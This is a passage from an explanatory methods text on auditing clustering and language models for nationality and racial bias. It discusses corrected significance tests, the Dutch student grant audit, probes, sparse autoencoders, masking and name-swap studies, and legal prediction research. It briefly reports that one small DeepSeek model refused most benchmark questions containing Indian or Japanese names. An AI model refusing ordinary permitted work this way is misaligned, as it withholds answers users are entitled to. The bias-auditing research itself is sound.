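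Chen and Gao also used k-means to split text embeddings of 75 negative reviews of birth control drugs into two clusters, of 41 and 34 reviews. The standard test gave a p-value of 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the difference between the clusters, but a corrected test gave 0.14, so there was no good evidence of two real groups. With 300 reviews of drugs for depression, acne and birth control, the three clusters closely matched the conditions, and the corrected test supported all three differences between clusters, with p-values of 0.005 or less.

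The correction compares the observed gap only with gaps that would produce the same clusters. In an illustration by Gao and colleagues, the averages of two clusters are 4 units apart. Moving the clusters closer together and rerunning the algorithm produces the same two clusters only at distances of 2.8 or more. The corrected test therefore checks whether 4 is unusually large among distances of at least 2.8, rather than among all possible distances.

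*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) adapts this approach to k-means. Its test can be too cautious when the analyst has to estimate how the features vary together. In Chen and Gao's comparison, it confirmed none of the differences between the reviews for the three conditions. A high p-value from a corrected test is therefore weak evidence that clusters are artificial.

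The problem is less severe for a cluster-by-country table. If the algorithm had no country labels and the analyst fixed all the settings in advance, the clusters were not fitted to those labels, and the chi-square test can still work. The test becomes unreliable when the analyst tries many versions and reports the most striking one. Testing 50 countries separately at the 5% level would produce 2.5 false alarms on average even if nationality had no connection with the clusters. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each country would need a p-value below 0.001.

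Analysts can search text for a result in many ways, and *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) warns that people can easily find a plausible explanation for a grouping that arose by chance. It recommends splitting the documents at random, by default into equal halves. Researchers can develop their categories freely on the training half, but must fix them before testing their claim, once, on the other half. An analyst studying refugee decisions could find clusters in the training half, assign each remaining decision to the nearest cluster centre, and test whether Haitian cases are again concentrated in the same clusters.

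Gao and colleagues show that clustering half of the documents and assigning the other half to those clusters does not give a valid test of whether the clusters differ in the features that formed them, because the assignment uses those features again. The split can work for testing nationality if the country labels play no part in the assignment. But a random split of refugee decisions would put the same judge's stock paragraphs in both halves, so a pattern caused by those paragraphs would pass the test. Keeping all of a judge's decisions in the same half would make the test stricter.

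### The Dutch student grant audit

Holstege and colleagues used sample splitting in their 2025 audit of the Dutch student grant algorithm. Their data were tabular and contained no text. They clustered students by the three characteristics the risk rule mainly relied on: type of education, age group and distance from their parents' home. They had no information on any individual student's migration background.

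Their method, Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering, looks for groups that a decision rule treats differently. The chosen measure of bias here was whether the rule rated a student "high risk". The method starts with all students in one cluster. At each step, it divides the cluster in which this measure varies most in two, and keeps the division only if both parts are large enough. Because the students' characteristics were categories, the team used k-modes, a relative of k-means that represents a cluster by its most common categories and measures distance by counting mismatches.

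This search is especially prone to finding differences by chance because the risk rating guides the splits. The team therefore built the clusters on 80% of the students and tested them on the other 20%, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of clusters. In simulations with no true bias, differences found in the clustering data disappeared in the held-out data, and omitting the correction produced far too many false positives.

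The paper also describes a bootstrapped null distribution, which uses resampled data to estimate the differences that would appear without bias. However, the reported results for the student data come from ordinary chi-square tests on students held out for testing. Simulations in the appendix use a related method that shuffles the true outcomes. They show that the choice of method matters, because a model's predictions depend on its inputs and can differ between clusters even when the true outcomes don't.

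For 2014, the method divided 214,599 students into three clusters:

| Cluster | Share of students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3% | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 57.4% | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 50% | 41% |

Cluster 1 consisted entirely of university students, many of whom lived far from their parents. Students in cluster 3 were more often in vocational education and lived closer to home. Statistics Netherlands supplied migration totals for each combination of the three characteristics. Every combination belonged to a single cluster, so the team could add up the totals without knowing any individual's background. A separate analysis of 2019 data produced two clusters, with estimated shares of 36% and 14%.

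All three differences in risk ratings for 2014 were significant, but their sizes varied greatly. Among the students held out for testing, those in cluster 2 were rated high risk 1.95 percentage points less often than everyone else. With 42,920 students, this difference had a p-value of 1.73 × 10⁻⁶, although V was only about 0.02. For cluster 3, the difference was 35 percentage points and V was about 0.33.

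The audit is good evidence that clustering can point to a disadvantaged group without using the protected attribute. It was easier than a study of refugee decisions, because its three plain characteristics are much easier to interpret than the hundreds of coordinates in an embedding. Holstege and colleagues say that the tool can't establish unlawful discrimination without expert judgement.

The Dutch case also shows a limit of comparing similar cases. The rule gave students with the same recorded education, distance from home and age the same score, whatever their background. Comparing students who matched on those characteristics would have found no gap, even though the characteristics themselves put one group at a disadvantage. Comparing cases within a legal issue would likewise miss a disparity if a tribunal is quicker to raise relocation against Nigerians than against Mexicans.

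## What do probes, masking and word swaps reveal?

A table of clusters by country shows how the decisions were grouped, but not which features of their vectors led to that grouping. Probes, masking and word swaps can help investigate this. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute, such as nationality, from the vectors. If it predicts well, nationality is recoverable from them. Masking replaces chosen words with neutral placeholders to test whether a result depends on those words. A word swap replaces one cue with another, such as a Nigerian name with a Mexican one, to test whether changing that cue alone changes the result.

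The checks can produce different results on the same vectors. For example, when decisions cluster by legal issue, a probe may still recover each claimant's country, and swapping the country may change a decision's vector without moving it to another cluster.

### Training a probe

To build a probe for Nigerian nationality, the analyst sets some decisions aside and fits a logistic regression to the embeddings of the rest:

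$$P(\text{Nigerian} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}$$

Here *x* is the embedding of a decision. The analyst fits weights *w* and a constant *b* to give Nigerian decisions high probabilities and other decisions low ones, then scores the probe on decisions that were not used in training.

Accuracy can be misleading here. If 5% of the decisions are Nigerian, a probe that labels every decision "not Nigerian" is right 95% of the time. The area under the curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the chance that the probe gives a random Nigerian decision a higher score than a random decision from another country, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

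A probe can also score well on legal content alone. Suppose again that 80% of country A's decisions depend on relocation and 80% of country B's on credibility. A probe that detected only the legal issue would identify the right country 80% of the time without using any place names. Testing it only on relocation decisions would show this, because its AUC would fall to 0.5.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept probes as a way to audit representations for sensitive information. They reject the common inferences that a model uses whatever information a probe can find and that a low probe score proves the information is absent. A simple probe may miss information that a more complex one would recover.

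A complex probe may score well by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task with random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that linear probes tend to be more selective than non-linear ones.

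An analyst could apply this to refugee decisions using Canada's former list of designated countries. Suppose a probe predicts with 95% accuracy whether a claimant's country was on the list. To check whether this is because the embedding represents how safe a country is, the analyst could train a second probe to predict whether the country is on a fake list of random countries. If the second probe reaches 93%, the selectivity is only two points, and the first probe probably just learned which countries were on the real list.

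### British and Chinese personas in Gemma 3 4B

In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) trained a nationality probe on Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model with four billion parameters. They had the model write 270 introductions to research articles, mostly about academic English and the teaching of engineers. They paired each of 45 prompt templates with six personas, three British and three Chinese, which also varied in academic role and language of instruction.

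For each text, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over the words it had generated. This gave 2,560 numbers at each of the network's 35 layers, or processing stages. A logistic regression then predicted the persona's nationality from these numbers. It did best at layer 18:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe, cross-validated on 216 texts | 0.968 |
| Probe, on 54 texts set aside | 1.000 |
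| Probe with shuffled nationality labels, average of 100 shuffles | 0.499 |
| Word-frequency classifier, cross-validated | 0.371 |
| Word-frequency classifier, on the texts set aside | 0.463 |
| Probe trained on one family of prompts and tested on another | 0.589 to 0.933 |

The transfer test used three families of prompts, two about language teaching and one about engineering, ethics and social theory. Accuracy exceeded 0.844 in five of the six train-test pairings, but not when a probe was trained on one of the language-teaching families and tested on the third family. The probes therefore did not depend entirely on topic, though a change of topic could badly weaken them.

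Shuffling the labels can reveal a mistake in the procedure, such as test labels leaking into training, but it is otherwise a weak control. When every text gets its own random label, memorising the training texts doesn't help a probe classify new ones, so any probe should score about 0.5. The reported selectivity of 0.469 therefore adds little to the raw accuracy.

The word-frequency result is odd because it is below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The balanced design may explain this. Each template produced three British and three Chinese texts, so setting aside one British text leaves two British and three Chinese texts on the same topic. A classifier that matches texts by topic would then tend to wrongly guess "Chinese". If so, the low score shows that topic dominated the word counts, but not that the words contained no information about nationality. Keeping all six texts from a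 template on the same side of the split would remove this problem.

The main limitation is that the researchers assigned the nationality in the prompt and studied no human authors, British or Chinese. They excluded the activations for the prompt's own words, but a language model draws on the prompt whenever it generates a new word, so the instruction to be Chinese can carry over into later activations. The probe may have detected that instruction rather than anything about the writing. The transfer test can't rule this out, because the same personas appeared in all three families. A better control would be to feed the finished texts back into the model without the personas and retrain the probe.

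Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their probe does not show whether the model used the information about nationality when writing. They compared the full texts sentence by sentence and found no significant differences in grammar or in features such as hedging. They did find some differences at the words where the probe gave its most extreme scores, but they had selected those words because they separated the nationalities well. The study is good evidence that a model's activations can contain information about nationality that is hard to see in its text, but it can't show how much of that information an embedding picks up from a tribunal's decision.

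### A feature for race in hospital notes

A probe's weights are hard to interpret, because a single number in a vector rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector in a form that is easier to read. An encoder turns the activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly all entries are zero, and a decoder *D* uses that list to rebuild the original. In the standard version, training minimises

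$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total size of the entries in *z*, so the autoencoder learns to represent each input with only a few of them. The entries of *z* are the features, and researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features on two Gemma 2 models. They gave the models discharge summaries of Black and white patients and trained a probe to predict race from the features. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American", and it alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.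 It also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

The researchers then tested whether the feature affected the models' answers. They took 500 descriptions of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. In a steering test, they increased the feature's activation, rebuilt the vector and let the model continue from there:

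$$z'_r = z_r + \alpha z_{\max}$$

Here *r* is the feature, *z*<sub>max</sub> is the largest activation of any feature for that input, and α sets the strength. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Steering with a feature for white identity changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. After steering, none of the models' explanations for their answers mentioned race.

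These figures overstate how much race matters in ordinary use, because the researchers chose α on a separate sample to get many "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. The feature also responds to signs of violence, so increasing it may have made the patient seem more violent as well as Black, which makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to race.

Turning the feature off reduced stereotypes in a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. This share fell to 46% with the feature off, but only to 64% with a prompt warning against stereotypes. When the larger model invented patients with uterine fibroids, the share fell from 99% to 73% with the feature off and to 84% with the prompt.

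The method barely worked on more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace inserted "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical cases and asked the models to assess a diagnosis or decide on pain medication. The inserted race changed the log-odds of a "yes" by between 0.15 and 0.51 in either direction. An upward change of that size would raise a 50% chance to between about 54% and 62%. Setting several race-related features to zero made no difference in three of the five tests and a marginal difference in the other two. Telling the model to ignore race reduced the gap in four tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

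Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic notes. Refugee decisions could have the same problem. A feature that responded to both "Nigeria" and findings about relocation would give an analyst a useful lead, but switching it off could remove part of the legal content.

### Native-language identification

Masking has a longer history in native-language identification, the task of guessing a writer's first language from text in a second one. A classifier is supposed to use habits such as leaving out "the", but place names are often easier to use. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, trained a neural network on about 260,000 Reddit posts by people with ten first languages. The network was likely to label a post "Swedish" if it mentioned Sweden. It was right 52.5% of the time on forums about Europe but only 25.7% of the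 time on other forums, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The researchers listed the words most strongly associated with each language. When they masked the top 20 for each language in the test posts, accuracy on the European forums fell from 52.5% to 32.8%. When they also masked those words in the training posts and retrained the network, accuracy was 38.7%. The initial drop shows how much the original classifier relied on the words, while the result after retraining shows how well other clues could replace them. An analyst can make the same distinction with clusters by assigning the masked decisions to the old cluster centres, then clustering them again from scratch.

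The lists also show why automatic masking is risky. The Finnish list included "sauna" and "nokia", which a list of country names would miss, but the German list included "refugees" and "asylum", presumably because of the political debate at the time. A similar method applied to refugee decisions could remove legal terms just because they were more common in cases from one country.

Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 identified the writer's first language for 91.7% of the essays in a standard test, without any training examples. A high score like this doesn't show which clues a model used.

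Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, tested this with essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers. They added misleading hints and told the models to ignore them. For one large model, Llama 3.3 70B, the F1 scores were:

| Essay | Original wording | Names and places masked |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.5 | 96.4 |
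| With a misleading name and address | 24.6 | 95.6 |
| With a misleading cultural stereotype | 31.0 | 28.3 |

Masking names and places made almost no difference to how the model classified the unchanged essays, so it could classify them without those cues. Yet adding a false name and address was enough to cause misclassification. An analyst who tried only masking could wrongly conclude that names and places had no effect on the model. Masking also didn't counter a remark about drinking espresso at the bar, which suggests an Italian writer without naming a person or place.

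Uluslu and colleagues got steadier results when separate prompts examined features such as grammar and vocabulary and a final prompt combined the findings. The F1 score then stayed between 73 and 75 whichever hint they added, but this was more than 20 points below the ordinary prompt's score on unchanged essays. A later study, *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), masked non-English words as well as places, nationalities and personal names. In refugee decisions, this masking would hide Somali or Yoruba terms, but not an interpreter's favourite English phrases.

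### What masking leaves behind

Race can also remain detectable in records after explicit references to it are removed. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed such references from nursing notes at two American hospitals. Their best models could still distinguish Black from white patients, with an AUC of 0.83 at the first hospital and 0.78 at the second. At the first hospital, removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the AUC only to 0.73. Physicians who read a sample of the redacted notes identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time, so a human reader could easily have thought the masking had worked.

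Some of the remaining clues had medical content. "Sickle" pointed to Black patients because sickle cell disease is more common among them. Others, such as "husband", are harder to justify. Among married women, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. Masking both words would make race harder to predict, but masking "sickle" would also remove a diagnosis.

The traces can also affect decisions. In a simulation, Adam and colleagues invented a treatment that eligible Black patients received less often than eligible white patients, and trained a model to recommend it based on the redacted notes. A gap of 30 percentage points in the training data led to a gap of nearly 10 points in the model's recommendations.

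California law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from police reports with names, mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested software they had developed for this purpose. On their measure, the required masking still left clues to the arrested person's race. Masking locations and further physical details as well removed 43.1% of the remaining signal. Removing locations makes more sense for charging decisions than for refugee claims, since a prosecutor can often assess an alleged assault without knowing the neighbourhood.

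### Swapping names in otherwise identical texts

A swap leaves the rest of the text intact. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, used this method to test models that label texts for researchers. The study inserted first names associated with five ethnic groups into 211 short self-introductions and changed nothing else. Nineteen language models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the people described, giving about four million answers in total. The table shows some of the average differences from otherwise identical texts with White names:

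| Names | Question | Difference in "yes" answers (percentage points) | Models with a difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | Hireable? | +7.6 | 19 of 19 |
| Black | Self-disciplined? | −6.0 | 18 of 19 |
| Black | Aggressive? | +1.2 | 18 of 19 |
| Asian | Intelligent? | +4.3 | 17 of 19 |
| Asian | Sociable? | −4.0 | 18 of 19 |
| Hispanic | Poor? | +2.2 | 18 of 19 |

Most of these effects are small. Of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and minority group, only 116 showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The agreement between models is more persuasive, although eight of them came from OpenAI and probably share some training data and methods. A few percentage points could still matter to a researcher who uses such labels to compare groups, because the labels would create part of the difference between them.

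The names may signal more than ethnicity. The list for Black women includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, names that may suggest an older person, and the Arab list includes Rajesh, an Indian name. A typical text also contained only a greeting with the name and two bland sentences about liking quiet or routine, so the name was among the few clues available to a model. A name might have much less influence in a long refugee decision.

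A second experiment changed the dialect instead of the name. The models judged introductions in African American Vernacular English as hireable 30.5 percentage points less often than versions with the same content in Standard American English, whereas Black names had raised hireability by 3.1 points. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. For refugee decisions, this is a reason to test how an interpreter renders the testimony as well as which names appear in it. However, the dialect versions changed many words at once, so the experiment can't show which words mattered.

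Comparing two groups doesn't show which one the model treats unusually, so *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) adds a neutral baseline by using the letters X and Y in place of names from seven nationality groups. For 23 of 29 models, accuracy with any group's names stayed within 4.7 percentage points of the baseline. One small DeepSeek model did 13 to 34 points worse with names than with letters, but most of the variation between nationalities came from refusals to answer. It refused 46% of the questions with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. Its accuracy on the questions it answered ranged only from 51% to 57%. Swap tests should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers.

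### A masking test for a refugee decision

An invented Somali decision shows how the two methods would work in this field:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The claimant fears al-Shabaab in Kismayo, Somalia, but could live safely in Mogadishu. |
| Country masked | The claimant fears al-Shabaab in Kismayo, COUNTRY, but could live safely in Mogadishu. |
| All names masked | The claimant fears ARMED-GROUP in CITY-A, COUNTRY, but could live safely in CITY-B. |
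| Country swapped | The claimant fears al-Shabaab in Kismayo, Mexico, but could live safely in Mogadishu. |
| All names swapped | The claimant fears a drug cartel in Guadalajara, Mexico, but could live safely in Mérida. |

Masking only the country name achieves little. Suppose 300 of 10,000 decisions are from Somalia, and 270 of these mention al-Shabaab, as do 30 decisions from other countries, such as Kenya. After the analyst removes "Somalia", a decision that mentions al-Shabaab still has a 90% chance of being Somali, compared with 3% for the whole collection. Mentions of the two cities would make the guess even easier.

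Masking all the names removes these clues but keeps the structure of the reasoning. A reader can still see that the tribunal considered a move from one city to another, but can't tell whether the second city was safe, which is what the case depends on. A placeholder for an armed group can also be a clue if such groups appear mainly in decisions from a few countries.

The analyst should choose the passages to embed before masking any words, so that masking doesn't change where the software cuts off a long decision. They should then embed each version, assign it to the original clusters and measure the gap between countries within each legal issue. Next, they should cluster the masked texts afresh and train a new probe on them. As a control, they should also mask the same number of randomly chosen words with similar frequencies in another version, because removing any words could disturb the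 clusters.

Suppose cluster 1 originally contains 68% of Somali relocation decisions and 32% of Mexican ones, a gap of 36 percentage points. Masking the country names reduces the gap to 30 points and masking all the names reduces it to 8, but masking words at random leaves it at 35. Most of the gap then depends on the names, which may still be legally relevant.

### A swap test for a refugee decision

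Changing only the country to Mexico makes the sentence contradictory, because Kismayo is in Somalia. If the vector changes, the model may be responding to the contradiction rather than to nationality. Swapping every name makes the sentence coherent but can make the facts false, and it changes the legal case as well as the nationality cue. The tribunal's evidence concerned al-Shabaab and Mogadishu, and nobody has established that this claimant would be safe from a cartel in Mérida.

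A fairer test needs decisions in which the country doesn't affect the outcome. Appeals that a tribunal rejects only because they arrived too late are good candidates. The analyst can replace "Somalia" with "Mexico" in the background paragraph without changing the deadline, the filing date or the reasons for missing the deadline. The analyst would have to leave out any decision in which events in Somalia explained the delay.

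Suppose the analyst finds 400 such decisions and assigns the altered versions to the original clusters. Swapping the country moves 60 decisions to a different cluster, while swapping the claimant's first name for another from the same country moves only 8. Because the legal content has not changed, this would be good evidence that country words can act as surface cues. Versions with "Country X" would show whether the decisions moved because Somalia was removed or because Mexico was added.

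The result would not show how much of the country pattern among relocation decisions comes from surface cues, because the same words also carry legal content in those decisions. The analyst could try changing only incidental mentions, such as the city where the claimant went to school. But the tribunal might have used even a school in Kismayo as evidence that the claimant comes from there.

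## Can legal experts or language models separate relevant wording from irrelevant wording?

Deciding whether a school in Kismayo matters to a claim takes legal knowledge, but no refugee lawyer has time to read 59,000 decisions. Researchers have used two methods that need only a small amount of expert time. Some ask an expert to sort the words that a model relies on. Others have experts define legal categories, which a language model then applies to every decision.

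### Sorting the words a model relies on

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) used this kind of word sorting in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*. They trained neural networks to predict the outcome of individuals' complaints against states from the facts section of the Court's decisions. Court staff finalise that section only after the judges have decided, so its wording can reveal the outcome. The study did not use clustering.

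To find suspicious words, the team used decision trees, which sort texts by yes-or-no questions such as whether a text contains "lawyer". Each tree was only three questions deep, so it could use at most seven words. The team removed those words from the texts, trained another tree on what was left, and repeated this several times. A filter kept out very rare words by scoring each word *t* for each outcome *y*:

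$$\text{LMI}(t,y) = p(t,y)\,\log\frac{p(t \mid y)}{p(t)}$$

The logarithm is positive if the word is more common with that outcome than in general. The factor *p(t,y)* gives more weight to words that occur often. A co-author who is an expert on the Court then sorted the words from the trees into legally relevant and spurious ones.

The last step, adversarial training, discourages the network from using the spurious words. One part of the network turns a text into a vector, and a classifier predicts the outcome from that vector. Extra classifiers, called discriminators, try to tell from the same vector whether the text contains each spurious word. Each discriminator tries to reduce its own error, *L*<sub>k</sub>, while the rest of the network tries to reduce

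$$L_{\text{outcome}} - \sum_k \lambda_k L_k$$

The discriminators' error is subtracted from the total that training minimises, so the total is lower when the discriminators fail, and λ sets how much lower. Suppose a small change makes the vector record "lawyer" more clearly, which lowers the outcome error by 0.02 and the discriminator's error by 0.10. With λ at 0.1, the total falls by 0.01 and training favours the change. With λ at 0.5, the total rises by 0.03 and training works against it. The network can therefore keep using a spurious word if the word reduces the outcome error enough. A discriminator's failure also does not prove that the information has gone.

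An analyst with clusters but no outcome labels could train the trees to predict which cluster a text belongs to. The method might still miss nationality-linked wording, since the expert's published lists of spurious words contain no place names or demonyms, possibly because the filter favours common words. Santosh and colleagues handled countries separately by training a discriminator to predict which state the complaint was against. That state is only a rough proxy for the applicant's nationality, since an Afghan can bring a complaint against Greece.

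### "Represented" and "national"

In the simplest task, the model predicted whether the Court had found any violation. The training data contained 3,551 violations and 3,549 "non-violations". About 2,600 of the non-violations were inadmissible complaints, which the Court had rejected on formal or procedural grounds without deciding whether the state had violated anyone's rights. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) checked the labels and counted only 652 findings of no violation.

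The European Court of Human Rights used different templates for admissibility decisions and judgments. In *Application no. 51326/99* (2005), an admissibility decision, the facts section opens with the statement that the applicants "are Turkish nationals" and are "represented before the Court" by a lawyer practising in Istanbul. In *Güveç v. Turkey*, a judgment it deliberated on in December 2008, the Court put these details in a separate section on procedure. The dataset included only the facts sections, so the stock sentence appeared only in the inadmissible cases.

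As a result, "represented" occurred in 68% of the non-violation texts and 17% of the violation texts. Because the two groups were almost the same size, the chance that a text containing the word was a non-violation was

$$\frac{0.68}{0.68 + 0.17} = 0.80$$

Predicting "non-violation" whenever the word "represented" appeared, and "violation" otherwise, would have been right about 76% of the time without any knowledge of human rights. When Santosh and colleagues inserted "represented" into the facts of a violation case, the predictions of their trained networks changed.

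The expert's list of spurious words for this task also included "national", "lawyer", "practising" and "summarised", all of which fit the standard opening of an admissibility decision. That opening uses "national" whether the applicant is Turkish or Polish, so the word doesn't distinguish one nationality from another, though an analyst looking for bias could easily misread it. It indicates that the text comes from an admissibility decision, and it predicted the label only because of how researchers had built the dataset. Masking "Turkish" would have left "national" in place as a predictor.

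Templates also change, so an expert would have to repeat the sorting for newer decisions. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Bülent Bekdemir v. Türkiye* (2025), the sentence about the applicant's lawyers appears in the facts and his nationality appears in the preamble. The Court found a violation, but a model trained on the older texts could associate "represented" with no violation.

### Did the networks focus on more relevant facts?

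The team checked this by comparing the paragraphs that most influenced each prediction with paragraphs that an expert had marked as relevant. If the expert had marked six paragraphs, the team took the model's top six and counted the matches. In Task A, the model had to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the state had violated:

| Version | Agreement with expert (%) | Macro F1 for prediction (%) |
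|---|---|---|
| Randomly scored paragraphs | 36.65 | – |
| Baseline network | 40.10 | 58.80 |
| Paragraph numbers deleted | 41.93 | 58.35 |
| Also discouraged from using the state | 43.56 | 56.40 |
| Also discouraged from using text length | 43.12 | 58.88 |
| Also discouraged from using spurious words | 44.48 | 58.47 |
| All of these measures | 45.95 | 58.06 |

The full method raised agreement by almost six points, a real improvement over a baseline that was only 3.5 points better than random. Deleting paragraph numbers accounted for nearly two of those points. But more than half of the model's top paragraphs were still ones the expert had not marked. The comparison covered just 50 cases, and each score has a standard error of about three points.

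The choice of expert also matters. For Task A, another team's annotator marked the paragraphs, looking for signs of what the applicant alleged rather than what the Court found. For the simplest task, the same expert sorted the words and marked the paragraphs, so higher agreement may partly mean that the model moved closer to one person's view.

Prediction scores barely changed. Macro F1 fell by less than a point in Task A and rose from 81.2 to 81.5 in the simplest task. Researchers therefore can't tell from a prediction score whether a model relies on relevant wording. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar mismatch between accuracy and the quality of legal reasoning in language models asked to assess European Court cases. Two of the three set-ups tested were right 77% of the time, the same as always answering "violation", and the third got one more case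 right, although the quality of their reasoning differed markedly.

### Why did the expert reject "religious"?

The expert judged whether each word could enter legal reasoning on its own. "Religious" failed this test because, in the expert's view, the legally relevant word in "religious freedom" is "freedom", and restrictions on religion can come up under several articles of the Convention.

The decision about "religious" is easier to defend for the original task, in which the model was given the articles the applicant had invoked and had to predict which of them the Court found violated. A complaint about religion can succeed or fail, so the word alone shouldn't determine the result. But religion is one of the five grounds in the Refugee Convention. If an analyst reused the list to cluster refugee decisions, the clusters might no longer separate people who fear persecution for their faith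 from people who fear a gang.

"Hearing" is a harder case. The expert rejected it for Task A, although Article 6 of the European Convention guarantees a fair hearing. In the facts of *Bekdemir*, the word mostly appears with the dates of court sessions, while in the legal part it refers to the right at stake. The adversarial method can't distinguish these uses, because its discriminators only detect whether a word occurs in the text.

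Showing the expert whole sentences would help. Someone who saw twenty sentences containing "Lagos" could separate findings about safety from details of the claimant's schooling. Namazov and colleagues found that short fragments are not enough. They gave a legal expert the passages that two automatic methods had extracted as a model's reasons for predicting a violation. For ten cases, the expert judged that nine sets of passages from one method and seven from the other neither supported the result nor were sufficient to reach it. Many were broken phrases such as "stated that, based".

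Experts can also disagree when they have the full context. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two human rights experts to highlight the relevant text in the facts of 40 cases, separately for each article at issue. They measured agreement word by word with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

*p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The average was only 0.24. Agreement was lower for Article 6, which has many parts. The experts said they needed to know which part the applicant had invoked, so some of the disagreement came from a vague question. Nobody appears to have tested whether two experts would sort the 2022 word lists the same way.

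### Naming the categories first

Experts and models don't have to decide whether a word is relevant in general if they are asked a more specific question. Sean Rehaag's *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, published in October 2026, demonstrates this on a large collection of Canadian decisions. Since March 2026, Canadian law has prevented refugee claims from reaching the Immigration and Refugee Board if they are made more than a year after the person's first entry. Critics argued that this would particularly affect people fleeing persecution over gender or sexual orientation, and Rehaag checked whether such claims were more common among late ones.

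Rehaag fixed the categories in advance. For each decision, a language model had to classify the claim as late, timely or unclear, and determine whether the claimant won. It also had to determine whether the claim involved gender, the combined category of sexual orientation and gender identity, both, or neither. This last classification depended on what the claimant alleged, whether or not the tribunal believed it. For Federal Court decisions, the model first had to check that the case was about a refugee decision by the Board.

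The most capable model Rehaag used, Claude Fable 5, coded a random sample of 600 decisions and noted the passage that supported each answer. A smaller model, Qwen3.5, coded the same sample and then the full set of 32,462 decisions, 28,852 of which remained in the analysis. Anyone can download Qwen3.5, so other researchers can repeat the study with an identical model. Finally, Rehaag read 100 other randomly chosen decisions and judged whether the smaller model's answers were reasonable:

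| Question | Same answer from both models | Reasonable according to Rehaag |
|---|---|---|
| Is this Federal Court case about a refugee decision? | 200 of 200 | 41 of 41 |
| Was the claim late? | 503 of 555 (90.6%) | 84 of 84 |
| Did the claimant win? | 554 of 555 (99.8%) | 84 of 84 |
| What was the basis of the claim? | 535 of 555 (96.4%) | 83 of 84 |

These results are strong, but the model's perfect score for timing in the human review somewhat overstates its accuracy. In 11 of the 84 decisions, Rehaag would have answered "unclear" but accepted the model's "timely" as defensible. Rehaag was also the only reviewer and knew what the study expected to find. The comparison between models shows how well the smaller one can replace the larger one, but it doesn't measure how often either is right.

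The smaller model also missed some of the late claims, which mattered most. It found 37 of the 46 claims (80%) that Claude Fable 5 had coded as late. Its "late" labels were usually right, though. Rehaag read 25 more decisions with that label and, across both samples, judged 32 of 33 "late" labels reasonable.

Rehaag also read 50 excluded decisions and found that the original search had left out Federal Court decisions that named the Board but not the division that had heard the claim. No coding score could have revealed this problem. Rehaag then widened the search and added 397 refugee cases.

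### Could country still explain the result?

Gender, sexual orientation or gender identity was at issue in 41.5% of late claims and 31.1% of timely ones. Rehaag did not control for country of origin, so nationality could confound this difference even with accurate labels.

An invented example shows how combining countries could create a gap between late and timely claims. Countries A and B have 1,000 claims each. In A, 20% of claims are late and 50% involve gender or sexual orientation. In B, the figures are 5% and 20%. Within each country, late and timely claims are equally likely to involve these grounds. When the countries are combined, 110 of the 250 late claims involve them (44%), compared with 590 of the 1,750 timely ones (34%). This gap is about as large as the one Rehaag found.

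This does not show that country of origin explains the real gap. Comparing late and timely claims from the same country would be a good test, and another researcher could run it by adding country of origin to the data and code Rehaag has published.

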